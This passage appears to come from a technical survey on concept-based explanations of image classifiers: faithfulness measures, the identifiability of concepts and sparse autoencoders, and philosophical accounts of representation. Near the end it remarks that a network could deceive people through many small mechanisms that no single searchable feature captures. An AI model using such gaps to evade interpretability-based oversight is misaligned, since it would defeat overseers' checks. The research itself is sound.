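Many of these methods come with their own measure of faithfulness. Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja criticised the existing measures in *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* (2025). Kumar and Ahuja developed the criticism in a revised version, *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026).

Some measures delete concepts in order of importance and record how quickly the classifier's performance falls. A steep fall is supposed to show that the concepts mattered. But painting a concept's pixels grey or setting its strength to zero may leave some of it behind or damage other concepts. Deletion can also produce images or activation vectors unlike any the network normally processes, and a nonlinear network may respond to them unpredictably. This second problem is less serious at the last layer, where the remaining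 computation is linear.

Other measures use a surrogate, a function that computes the output from the concepts. The best known is the completeness score of a method called ConceptSHAP. It subtracts the accuracy of guessing from both the surrogate's accuracy and the classifier's, then divides the first result by the second. If the classifier is right on 81% of images, the surrogate on 73% and guessing on 1%, completeness is (73 − 1)/(81 − 1) = 0.9.

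This score measures only whether the top answer is right, so it ignores errors in the other classes and the importances that the explanation assigns to its concepts. The surrogate also contains a small neural network, trained to rebuild the layer from the concepts, which can perform computations that the reader never sees.

Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures by checking whether scores get worse as an explanation becomes more random. They started with a perfect explanation, in which the only concept for each class is the classifier's own weights for that class. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts too. ICE's score stayed perfect when only the importances were random, because its measure doesn't use them. ConceptSHAP's surrogate agreed with the classifier on 9% of images when it had the perfect concepts and on 97.6% when it had random ones. With a different training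 loss, the agreement was about 6% in both cases. Because the score varies this much with the surrogate's training, it reveals little about the concepts.

### A stricter measure

Their replacement, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), allows only arithmetic that a reader could follow. For each class, it multiplies the value c of each concept by its importance α and adds up the results:

ŷ = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + α₃c₃ + …

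SURF then compares these estimates with the classifier's scores for all classes. One error is the average difference between the raw scores. The other is the earth mover's distance, the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two sets of predictions equal. If the classifier gives goldfinch 0.7, canary 0.2 and sparrow 0.1, and the concepts give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance is 0.2 even though the top class is the same.

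The 2025 version also accounted for where a concept appears in the image. If a classifier counts blue only near the top of an image, where it usually means sky, a surrogate that adds up blue over the whole image will score a photograph of the sea too high. Kumar and colleagues therefore gave each concept its own weights for the 49 positions.

They tested this version on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 101 classes of the Caltech-101 photo collection, with 49 concepts per class. The table gives the earth mover's distance for the explanations as published, after refitting the importances, and after refitting both importances and locations. The last column shows how often the top answer then matched the classifier's.

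| Method | As published | Importances refitted | Locations refitted too | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.977 | 0.308 | 0.121 | 95.0% |
| CRAFT | 0.799 | 0.420 | 0.203 | 89.8% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.870 | 0.631 | 0.426 | 76.2% |
| Clustering | 0.120 | 0.534 | 0.203 | 89.5% |
| PCA | 0.879 | 0.216 | 0.055 | 98.9% |
| Concepts trained to match the output | – | 0.123 | 0.023 | 99.6% |

The first column is a harsh comparison, because the designers of these methods did not intend their importances for this arithmetic. All the methods appear to do very badly in it except clustering, whose raw scores were off by 107 on average. Refitting the importances removes about two-thirds of ICE's error without changing its concepts, so much of that error came from the importances.

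The gain from locations also doesn't extend to most modern image classifiers, which average over positions. Kumar and colleagues had removed the averaging stage from ResNet-50, and they acknowledge that locations don't help when it is kept. The revised version works with averaged layers and leaves locations out.

PCA's concepts did much worse on unfamiliar images. When Kumar and colleagues applied the same explanations to small grey pictures of clothing, agreement between PCA's concepts and the classifier fell from 98.9% to 57.8%, while agreement for the concepts trained to match the output stayed at 98%. The classifier hadn't changed, so PCA's concepts had presumably relied on correlations in the original photographs, as in the earlier example where feathers stood in for beaks. Small, deliberate changes to familiar photographs harmed both kinds of explanation, raising the distance from 0.038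 to 0.627 for PCA and from 0.009 to 0.388 for the trained concepts.

For the revised benchmark, Kumar and colleagues tested seven methods, including a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on three tasks: recognising objects, predicting facial attributes and estimating age. The classifiers were a ResNet-50, a MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer. For object recognition, the other methods had five concepts per class, 505 in total. The SAE also had 505, with five active at a time. The researchers repeated this task on VGG11 and InceptionV3. On VGG11, ICE matched the classifier's top answer for 93.7% of images, but its distance was 0.616. CRAFT matched it for 51.0%, with a distance of 0.844. The SAE had the smallest distance on both classifiers, 0.567 on VGG11 and 0.226 on InceptionV3, so even on InceptionV3 it misplaced nearly a quarter of the probability.

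These figures show that the explanations, taken as a whole, don't reproduce the output, but the concepts may still be right. Suppose a classifier's raw scores are 4, 2 and 0, and an explanation halves all of them. The top probability drops from 0.87 to 0.67, a distance of 0.2, even though the concepts and their relative importances are right. With a hundred classes, the same mistake can produce a much larger distance.

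### Training for agreement, or building it in

One response is to include the classifier's predictions when extracting the concepts. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, factorise the layer as ICE and CRAFT do, but minimise

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p‖q)

Here U holds the strengths and W holds the concepts. The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. In the second, p is the set of probabilities that the classifier computes from the real activation vectors, and q is the set it computes from the reconstructed ones. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p and q are equal. For example, if p is (0.9, 0.1) and q is (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23.

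Concepts chosen only to reconstruct a layer's activations may not preserve the classifier's predictions. In one test on correctly classified photographs of trains, the classifier kept the right label for only 40% after CRAFT's reconstruction, and for all of them after FACE's. Across ten ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts each, FACE reduced the divergence between the original and reconstructed predictions from CRAFT's 0.400 to 0.221 on MobileNetV2, but only from 0.240 to 0.220 on ResNet-34. Bhusal and colleagues prove that a small divergence limits how far the probabilities can be off, but the limit is loose, since an average divergence of 0.22 still allows about a third of the probability to shift between classes.

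FACE also gives different explanations from CRAFT and ICE. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT highlighted hair, ICE the forehead and FACE other parts of the face. Bhusal and colleagues conclude from this that the classifier relies on facial features. It may, but FACE's closer match to the classifier's predictions doesn't establish that. Their other evidence comes from deleting and inserting concepts, which has the problems described above. They did not test whether people find FACE's concepts easier to understand.

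*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) goes further and builds the concepts into the classifier. It inserts an SAE into an image network and passes only the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers, so the output depends entirely on the concepts. All classes share a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which 8 to 32 are active at each position. ImageNet accuracy falls by less than three percentage points.

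The rest of the network consists of "B-cos" layers, which let us divide the output exactly among the concepts. A B-cos unit with weights w of length 1 takes the weighted sum of its input x and, in the simplest case, multiplies it by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between w and x. If w is (1, 0) and x is (3, 4), the sum is 3, the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 1.8. For this input, an ordinary weighted sum with weights (0.6, 0) gives the same output. A stack of such layers also reduces to one weighted sum for each input, so the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the class score.

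A concept's exact contribution does not predict what would happen if the concept were removed. In the example, the first number contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0, yet changing the second number from 4 to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. This happens because the weights themselves depend on the input. The contributions are still informative, since Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that deleting concepts in order of contribution lowered the class score faster than deleting them in the order given by older importance measures. But the contributions describe the modified network, and a different dictionary could divide the same score just as exactly.

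### How many concepts people can use

The often-quoted limit of 32 concepts comes from a study by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, most with little knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw ten photographs of scenes. Some groups received a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" or "lamp", and marked which were present in each photograph. Their marks were used to calculate a weighted sum for each of four possible scenes, and participants then chose the scene they thought the classifier had predicted. Another group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

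| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of present concepts recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Classifier's answer predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time and recognised a smaller share of the concepts, but their predictions hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. Concepts were also barely better than example images, even though Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the explanation gave the same answer as the classifier when the concepts were marked correctly.

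The number 32 comes mainly from a second part of the study, in which participants saw how accurate explanations of different lengths were and chose the one they preferred. Of these participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. So 32 is the longest list that a sizeable minority preferred. The study doesn't show that people suddenly fail beyond 32 concepts, because nobody had to use 64 in the recognition task. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that machine learning engineers might accept longer lists.

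The concepts in this study came from labelled photographs, which cause other problems. Ramaswamy and colleagues used two photo collections to find directions for the same 32 concepts in the same network. Directions from both collections detected the concepts well, but the two directions for a concept were nearly perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine below 0.1. Many concepts were also harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. On a scale where higher means easier, the class "bathroom" scored 43.3, while the concepts "toilet" and "shower" scored 39.9 and 18.8, so it seems unlikely that the classifier recognises bathrooms by first recognising showers.

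In a newer study by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable single concepts were on a five-point scale. Each concept came with the ten images that activated it most. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts much higher than individual channels of the original network. Marking the pixels responsible for each concept raised the ratings further, by about half a point for early layers. This is good evidence that people can understand these concepts one at a time, but the volunteers did not have to combine them to follow a decision.

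### The number a network needs

TraNCE uses 32 concepts based on the Ramaswamy study, but a limit on how many concepts people can follow has no obvious connection to how many features a network uses. The small numbers also usually cover one class at a time, as with the bird explainer. FACE's scores improve little beyond 25 concepts per class, but a classifier with 1,000 classes would need 25,000 concepts if the classes shared none.

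FaCT avoids this multiplication by sharing concepts, and a reader can look at only the largest contributions. In one photograph of a school bus, the concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the score. If every concept contributed that much, a reader would need twelve to account for half the score. A short list taken from an exact explanation can therefore omit most of the reasons for the decision.

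Kumar and Ahuja propose using SURF to choose the number of concepts, which earlier researchers had set arbitrarily. This helps avoid lists too short to reproduce the output, but it can't measure how many features the network has. At the averaged final layer, one concept per class is always enough for a perfect score, because that concept can be the classifier's own weights for the class, the same degenerate solution as in the bird explainer. If a method needs twenty concepts to do as well, it is because its concepts and importances don't combine easily into those weights. The network could have far more or far fewer than twenty features.

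## What mathematics says about whether the concepts are unique

The full bird explainer and its simpler variants used different concepts but matched the classifier almost equally well. Basic algebra shows how easily this can happen.

Suppose an explanation has two concepts, a and b, and estimates the score as y = 2a + b. Take any quantity t that we can compute from the activation vector, add it to the first concept and subtract twice as much from the second. The estimate doesn't change:

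2(a + t) + (b − 2t) = 2a + b

With a = 3 and b = 1, the score is 7. If t = b, the new pair is (4, −1), and the score is still 7.

Requiring the concepts to rebuild the activation vector doesn't rule out a change of concepts if the change is invertible, as it is here. The second new concept is −b, so we can flip its sign to get b, then subtract b from the first to get a. A decoder flexible enough to do this can rebuild from the new pair whatever it could rebuild from the old one. The change can also be much stranger. With t = y², the pair becomes (52, −97), which still gives 7, and we can undo the change because we can work out y from the new pair.

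The descriptions do differ in what they predict about interventions. Setting b to 0 in the original pair lowers the score from 7 to 6, while setting the second concept to 0 in the pair (4, −1) raises it to 8. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, worked out which changes of description preserve causal accounts when coordinates are grouped into blocks, one for each concept. Invertible changes within a block preserve every causal account built on whole blocks. Changes that mix blocks break at least one such account, though they may preserve others. If a method recovers only the blocks, we can therefore interpret interventions on a whole block but not on one coordinate inside it.

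Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a general version of the algebra for classifiers. They assume that the correct class probabilities depend on weighted sums of some underlying variables z, and that training finds the best possible solution. If the layer is large enough, its activation vector then has the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z)

where A is a fixed table of weights and ν(z) is a part that the final weighted sums cancel out. Training for the right output doesn't constrain ν(z), which can be nonlinear or arbitrary. In the two-concept example, the changes that cancel are the multiples of (1, −2). When five concepts feed one score, four of the five dimensions are free in this way, and the only quantity that output agreement fixes is the score itself.

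### What an orthogonality penalty leaves

Qi and colleagues' pull-away term penalises concepts whose values over the training photographs are not at right angles. Suppose that concepts a and b average zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so the penalty is 0. The change t = b turns them into a + b and −b, which have a squared cosine of 0.5, so the term penalises this change.

Now let t = −(a + b)/4. The new concepts are (3a − b)/4 and (a + 3b)/2. With a = 3 and b = 1, their values are 2 and 3, and the score is again 7. They are exactly uncorrelated over the photographs, so the penalty is still 0, even though each concept mixes a and b.

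The explainer also learns its readout weights, which leaves the concepts less constrained. If the concepts are uncorrelated and have equal variance, we can rotate them in any way and rotate the weights to match without changing the output. Five concepts can rotate through ten independent angles. Nonlinear changes are even harder to rule out, because the penalty only pushes ten averages towards zero, one for each pair of concepts.

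Statisticians met the rotation problem long before deep learning, in factor analysis, which explains measurements as weighted sums of a few hidden factors. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain the problem by counting in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. If the factors are uncorrelated and follow bell curves, the variances and covariances of the measurements contain all the available information about the weights. With five measurements and five factors, there are 25 weights to find but only 15 variances and covariances. The shortfall of ten corresponds to the ten angles needed to specify a rotation in five dimensions.

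A model is identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. In practice, researchers usually ignore harmless differences, such as the order and scale of the factors. A rotation does matter, because it changes what each factor means.

### Why independence is not enough

Independence is a stronger requirement than zero correlation. Two concepts are independent if knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the value of the other. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for concepts with this property. If the measurements are weighted sums of independent components, there are as many measurements as components, and at most one component follows a bell curve, ICA can recover the components except for their order and scale. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, a sum of independent quantities is usually closer to a bell curve than the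 quantities themselves. ICA can therefore find the original components by looking for the combinations of measurements that are furthest from a bell curve.

This works only because the mixing is linear. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if the mixing can be any function, there are always infinitely many solutions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the construction behind this result, which takes any two variables and makes a third that is independent of the first. For example, we could replace each bird's weight with its percentile among birds with the same wing length. The percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every wing length, so it is independent of wing length. Wing length and percentile together still determine weight, so no information is lost. We could also keep weight and replace wing length in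 the same way, so independence alone would let us treat any measured variable as a true component.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result about disentangled representations, in which changing one underlying factor changes only one number in the representation. For any two or more independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many invertible ways to rewrite them so that every new factor depends on every old one but the overall distribution does not change.

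Two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 illustrate this. Suppose their values are 0.50 and 0.84. We can convert each to the matching point on a bell curve, which gives 0 and 1, rotate this pair by 45 degrees to get −0.71 and 0.71, and convert back to get 0.24 and 0.76. If we do this to every input, the new factors are also independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both originals. A method that has only the data can't tell which pair is the original. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help.

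Locatello and colleagues allow that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit, and training may happen to lead to the right solution. But when they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods, the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

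### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

One remedy is to use an auxiliary variable, such as a class label, the time of a measurement or the environment in which it was made. Suppose two independent factors have variances of 1 and 4 in daylight photographs and 4 and 1 in the same number of night photographs. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, the new pair has a covariance of 1.5 in one group and -1.5 in the other. These cancel in the pooled data, so the rotated factors look as uncorrelated as the originals. If we know which photographs were taken at night, we can reject the rotated pair. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarizes the nonlinear version of this result, which requires that the components be independent given the auxiliary variable and that this variable change their distributions enough.

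Another remedy is to restrict the function that mixes the components. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) gives the classical choice, a linear function that never sends two different sets of components to the same measurements. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022), Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues studied restrictions suited to networks that are already trained. They assume that K true components produced the images and that a layer with K numbers stores them along K independent directions. The table gives four conditions under which those directions can be found without labels.

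| Method | True components | Directions in the layer | Property the method looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Perpendicular | Uncorrelated concepts |
| Independent component analysis | Independent, at most one following a bell curve | Any | Independent concepts |
| Disjoint mechanisms | Any | Any | Concepts that affect separate pixels |
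| Independent mechanisms | Any | Any | Concepts that affect pixels in perpendicular patterns |

The first two methods are poorly suited to photographs. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a classifier that mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most of the jack-o'-lanterns in its training images have dark backgrounds. Darkness and jack-o'-lanterns are correlated, so a method that looks for uncorrelated or independent concepts is not guaranteed to separate them.

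The last two methods allow any correlation between components, but require each component to affect the image in a distinct way. For disjoint mechanisms, a small change to a bird's wing must not alter any pixel that a small change to its head alters. Independent mechanisms are less strict, because two components can alter the same pixels if their patterns of change are perpendicular. For example, one component could brighten two pixels equally, (1, 1), and another could brighten the first and darken the second by the same amount, (1, −1). The layer's output must also stay the same under any change to an image that the components couldn't have caused.

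These guarantees cover a narrow case. They require that the components already lie along directions and that there are no more components than dimensions, which excludes superposition. They also concern the components that produced the images, and later layers may not use those components.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparse coding assumes that only a few features are active at once and does not require them to be independent. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider vectors that are weighted sums of at most k directions from a dictionary of m. Their main assumption is the spark condition, which requires that no two different sets of weights, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same vector. Equivalently, any 2k directions in the dictionary must be linearly independent.

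The dictionary from the goldfinch example, whose directions point east, north and along a slant, satisfies this for k = 1, because no two of its directions lie on the same line, but not for k = 2. That is why the point (3, 4) had only one single-entry description, while (1, 3) had at least two descriptions with two entries each.

Hillar and Sommer prove that the true dictionary is unique if it meets the spark condition and the sample is rich enough. Any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds every vector exactly, with at most k active entries for each, then has the same entries up to order and scale. When k is 1, the vectors lie on m lines through the origin, and any successful dictionary must have an entry along each line. When k is 2, the vectors with "cat" and "sofa" active span one plane, and those with "cat" and "garden" active span another. The two planes meet in a line along the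 "cat" direction.

This also shows why we can't separate two features that always occur together. If "cat" and "whiskers" are always active together, the flat pieces spanned by sets of active features never meet in the line for "cat" alone, and many pairs of directions describe the data equally well. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the same point. One-sided dependence also makes a direction ambiguous. If "goldfinch" never appears without "bird", we can add some of the "bird" direction to the "goldfinch" direction and compensate by lowering the strength of "bird".

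Another obstacle is the number of samples the theorem requires. When feature strengths are drawn at random, Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires k + 1 samples for every possible set of k active features. With 10 features and 2 active at a time, that is 135 samples. With 4,096 features and 40 active, it is about 10⁹⁸. Hillar and Sommer acknowledge that this number could be improved, and fewer samples may well be enough, but this version of the theorem can't guarantee that a dictionary trained on billions of activation vectors is unique.

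Later results relax some of the assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a uniqueness theorem that allows the number of features to be unknown and to exceed the number of dimensions, though the theorem identifies the smallest set of features that meets its conditions. Zhou and Klindt prove that if sparse variables determine the class labels through a compression that meets the spark condition, an optimally trained layer preserves enough information to recover each variable. In their simulations, ordinary dictionary learning recovered the variables fairly well when one was active at a time (average correlation about 0.86), but did notably worse as more became active.

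Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, deal with SAEs directly. They first prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough. For some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the data equally well but activate different entries, as with the two descriptions of (1, 3). They then give conditions under which two separately trained SAEs must nearly agree on both the dictionary and the codes:

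- Both SAEs rebuild almost every activation vector with low error.
- Entries that are active on the same input, or on any two inputs, have nearly perpendicular directions as a group.
- The active entries occur in varied enough combinations, so no two always appear together.
- Their strengths vary enough within each combination.

The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. Researchers can measure this theorem's second condition on a trained SAE, whereas the spark condition requires checking an enormous number of combinations.

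### How many features a layer can carry

A unique code may still be hard to read. Garg and colleagues prove that reading m features with plain weighted sums, when at most k are active, requires at least about (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions for a fixed tolerance. The roughly k² log m dimensions mentioned earlier are therefore close to the minimum.

The square comes from interference between active features. When k features are active, keeping each overlap below ε/k is enough to keep the total error in a reading below ε, and the number of dimensions this takes grows with the square of k/ε. Suppose there are a million features with strengths between −1 and 1, ten are active at a time, and each reading must be correct to within 0.5. The random construction that Garg and colleagues use needs about 22,000 dimensions. Squaring the number of features, to a trillion, only doubles this to 44,000.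 With a million features, allowing twenty to be active instead of ten quadruples it to 88,000. These are guarantees for the worst case, so a real layer may need fewer dimensions.

If a layer has fewer dimensions than this requirement but more than the roughly k log(m/k) that are enough for more elaborate decoding, its activation vector can fully determine the features even though no weighted sum recovers them accurately. Garg and colleagues show that adding an offset and an activation function to the weighted sum makes little difference. A standard SAE encoder consists of these parts, so it may be unable to find the code even when the code is unique.

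Nelson and colleagues found something similar in artificial data with 768 dimensions, 4,096 random directions and a fixed number of active features per sample. They trained SAEs that allow negative strengths and compared pairs of training runs. Of the entries active in either run, 49% were active in both. When a search algorithm chose the active entries using the same dictionaries, agreement rose to 91%, so the encoder caused much of the instability. An encoder that refined its output in five steps raised agreement to nearly 100%. But on activation vectors from real networks, this encoder lowered agreement, which the researchers attribute mainly to training difficulties.

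### Consequences for small and large codes

The bird explainer's objective includes none of the assumptions that would make its concepts unique. Its encoder is nonlinear, it has no auxiliary variable, and its concepts don't have to affect the image in separate ways. The five concepts could still be the network's features, since training may favour some solutions over others, but their agreement with the output is very weak evidence that they are.

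Requiring the concepts to explain several scores at once would rule out some alternatives. Suppose the concepts a and b must also produce a second score, a − b, which is 2 in the example. The pair (4, −1) gives 5, so we can reject it. In general, if five concepts reproduce five independent scores exactly through weighted sums, any other five that do so must be weighted sums of the first five, which excludes nonlinear alternatives but still allows linear blends.

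Five concepts trained on one score are almost unconstrained, but training on too many scores causes a different problem. Zhou and Klindt prove that when a layer has fewer dimensions than the outputs require, the best encoder is generally nonlinear in the underlying variables and doesn't identify them. In a simulation that required eight dimensions, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones at two, four and six dimensions, and both kinds were nearly perfect at eight and ten. The scores for 200 bird species could require up to 199 dimensions, so five concepts trained on all of them would probably be distorted summaries.

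The case for uniqueness is stronger for a large sparse code, provided that the features are directions, few are active at once and they occur in enough different combinations. An SAE doesn't test these assumptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an SAE can return a reconstruction even when the assumptions are false, and that a wider dictionary provides more candidate directions but doesn't show that the model uses them.

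Agreement between training runs also does not prove that the extracted concepts are the layer's real features. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes learning the same representation every time from recovering the true underlying variables. Suppose a layer stores feathers and beaks along separate directions, but the two features always appear in the training data with strengths in the ratio 3 to 4. The sparsest description is the single "goldfinch" direction from the earlier example. Every training run could find that direction and rebuild the activation vectors perfectly, even if one later neuron responds only to the feathers and another only to the beak.

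## What would make a feature the network's own

Even if only one sparse dictionary fits a layer's activation vectors, the network may not use that dictionary's entries, as the "goldfinch" direction shows. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats this as a general problem and distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model.

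Features of the activations help explain the statistics of a layer's activation vectors. One way to define them is as the features that give the shortest description of those vectors in bits. Features of the model are the quantities that structure its computations. They can be defined as the features that give the simplest graph of the whole network, where each feature is a node and a line joins two features if one helps to compute the other. A method applied to one layer in isolation, such as an SAE or principal component analysis, has no information about this graph, so the post argues that it will probably return features of the activations.

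### Structure that the network doesn't use

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and the points (x, y) always lie on a complicated curve in the available data, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. Someone studying its activation vectors may find the curve, although the network's computation doesn't depend on it. Real data contain far more regularities than a finite network could learn to use. Studying several layers together doesn't necessarily help, because a layer that only rotates the points passes the curve on to the next layer.

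Computation also leaves by-products that later layers don't use. The post gives the example of ten neurons that together approximate x². Later layers read only a single weighted sum of the ten, so the other nine dimensions don't matter. A simpler example is a network that computes the absolute value of x with two neurons. One outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. An input of 3 gives (3, 0) and an input of −3 gives (0, 3). The next layer adds the two numbers and gets 3 both times.

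An SAE would probably find two concepts here, "positive" and "negative". They are easy to interpret, and they rebuild every activation vector exactly, but nothing later in the network depends on the sign of x. The later computation depends on the sum, which lies along the direction (1, 1), and no activation vector points that way.

In this example we can find the right direction by looking at the next layer's weights. This would be much harder in a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons. The unused directions might even look meaningful, since they would activate on related inputs.

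### Colours and shapes

An SAE can also divide up the right information in the wrong way. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four entries could have one for each combination, so that each object activates one entry, or one each for blue, red, square and circle, so that each object activates two. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the total strength for each object is about 1.41 with the combinations and 2 with the separate entries, so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations.

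This preference reverses when, for example, three colours and three shapes are active at once in every pairing, because the combinations then need nine active entries and the separate properties need only six. Later layers might still use the less sparse description, and a researcher can't tell which one they use from the activation vectors alone.

Several commenters on the post accepted its examples but not its pessimistic title. One argued that knowing a network represents red things and square things is useful, even if the dictionary lists "red square". We can work out the effect of "red" on a later neuron from the effects of "red square" and "red circle", since these cover all the red objects. The reply was that the same defence would work for individual neurons. Their values describe the layer perfectly, and in principle we could work out everything else from them and the later layers,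 but a decomposition is supposed to make that unnecessary.

The reply is right that this standard is too low. It doesn't follow that SAE concepts are no better than neurons, because people can understand "red square" and often can't understand a neuron.

Another commenter suggested testing concepts by changing them inside the network. The result can depend on which change is made. In the absolute-value example, removing "positive" from (3, 0) lowers the output from 3 to 0, so the concept seems important. Replacing it with an equal amount of "negative" leaves the output at 3, which shows that the sign doesn't affect the output.

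In the comments, defenders of the Apollo Research post conceded that it is "not a knockdown argument", which is why its title includes "may be". The examples are hypothetical and don't establish how often real networks behave this way.

### Carrying information, using it and getting it wrong

On the most permissive philosophical account, a state of a brain or machine represents anything it carries information about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of smoke, which carries information about fire. By this standard, the activation vector (3, 0) represents the fact that x is positive. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that a person's heart rate would also represent excitement. They consider this standard legitimate for some research, but it leaves the content of a state unclear. For example, a brain cell that responds to edges simultaneously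 carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a piece of texture.

A stricter standard requires information that is relevant to the system's goals and in a form it could use. The signals leaving the eye contain enough information to identify an object, but identifying it takes a lot of further processing. For a rat in a maze, the texture of the walls might be easy to decode but irrelevant to finding the food. The strictest standard in Baker and colleagues' scheme requires the system to actually use the state, which is close to what the Apollo Research post requires of features of the model.

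In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory distinguishes the medium of a representation from its format. The medium is everything that can vary, and the format is the part of that variation that the system's operations are sensitive to. In the absolute-value example, the medium has two dimensions and the format has one.

Many philosophers add that a representation must be capable of error. Suppose a brain region responds identically to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. The region accurately indicates "a face or something like one" if we judge it only by the information it carries. We can call its response to an outlet a mistake only if we assume that its task is to recognise people. An SAE entry labelled "dog" that also responds to wolves raises the same problem. It could be a dog feature that makes mistakes or an accurate feature for dogs and wolves, and we can't tell which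 from the inputs alone.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) requires a representation to carry information, be used by the network and be able to misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation requirement and objects that Harding's criteria make a representation relative to one task, which limits what it can explain. Tasks are also central to the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, in which representations stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal algorithms that serve some task.

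These accounts all go beyond what a reconstruction score measures, and they help with an ambiguity in the word "feature". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that researchers use the word both for a component of the network, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as being a goldfinch. An extraction method can find the right component, which philosophers call the vehicle, but misidentify the property it represents, which they call the content.

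### The strong feature hypothesis

Searching for a network's own features assumes that the network has them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be disentangled into simpler factors, and compares them to cells in an organism. According to the strong feature hypothesis, every mechanism in a network works with such units, and each unit is a direction with a specific function. The most ambitious form of the hypothesis adds that people can understand each unit on its own. If that were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole network. Few researchers defend this view explicitly, but plans to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one seem to depend on it.

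Critics doubt that there is a natural set of simple concepts to catalogue. "Dog" might be one concept or a combination of many breeds, and it isn't obvious whether "greyhound" is simpler than "dog". A direction may also have a function unrelated to any property of the input. For example, computer programs often use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step. If a network had such a counter, the inputs that activated it most would probably look unrelated, and only the surrounding computation would explain it.

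A deeper objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge without storing it explicitly anywhere. If we explain a chess player's choice of move by saying that the player has a mental picture of the board, we still have to explain how the player chooses a move on that mental board. Adding more representations only postpones the problem, so at some point the system must simply behave the right way. Similarly, if we find an "Arabic" feature, we learn where the network stores the result of recognising Arabic, but not how it recognises it.

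The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it searched many moves ahead and the resulting positions were better on average. The program must represent its decision somewhere, but it may have no direction that represents the reason. It is less clear whether language models run searches like this internally, so the example shows only that knowledge without an explicit representation is possible.

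None of this undermines the weaker claim that many features are directions, but it does weaken arguments from absence. Researchers who find a feature for deception and show that the network uses it have learned something important. But if they search a huge catalogue and find no such feature, the network could still deceive people through many small mechanisms, none of which represents deception.

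### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Even if every feature is a direction, a layer may not have a single feature basis. Interpretability researchers have debated an imaginary language model that represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions. The dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal is a combination of them. Some circuits (parts of the network that do a specific job) use the animal directions, for example to look up facts about bison. Others use the attributes, for example to predict that a furry animal will bother someone with allergies.

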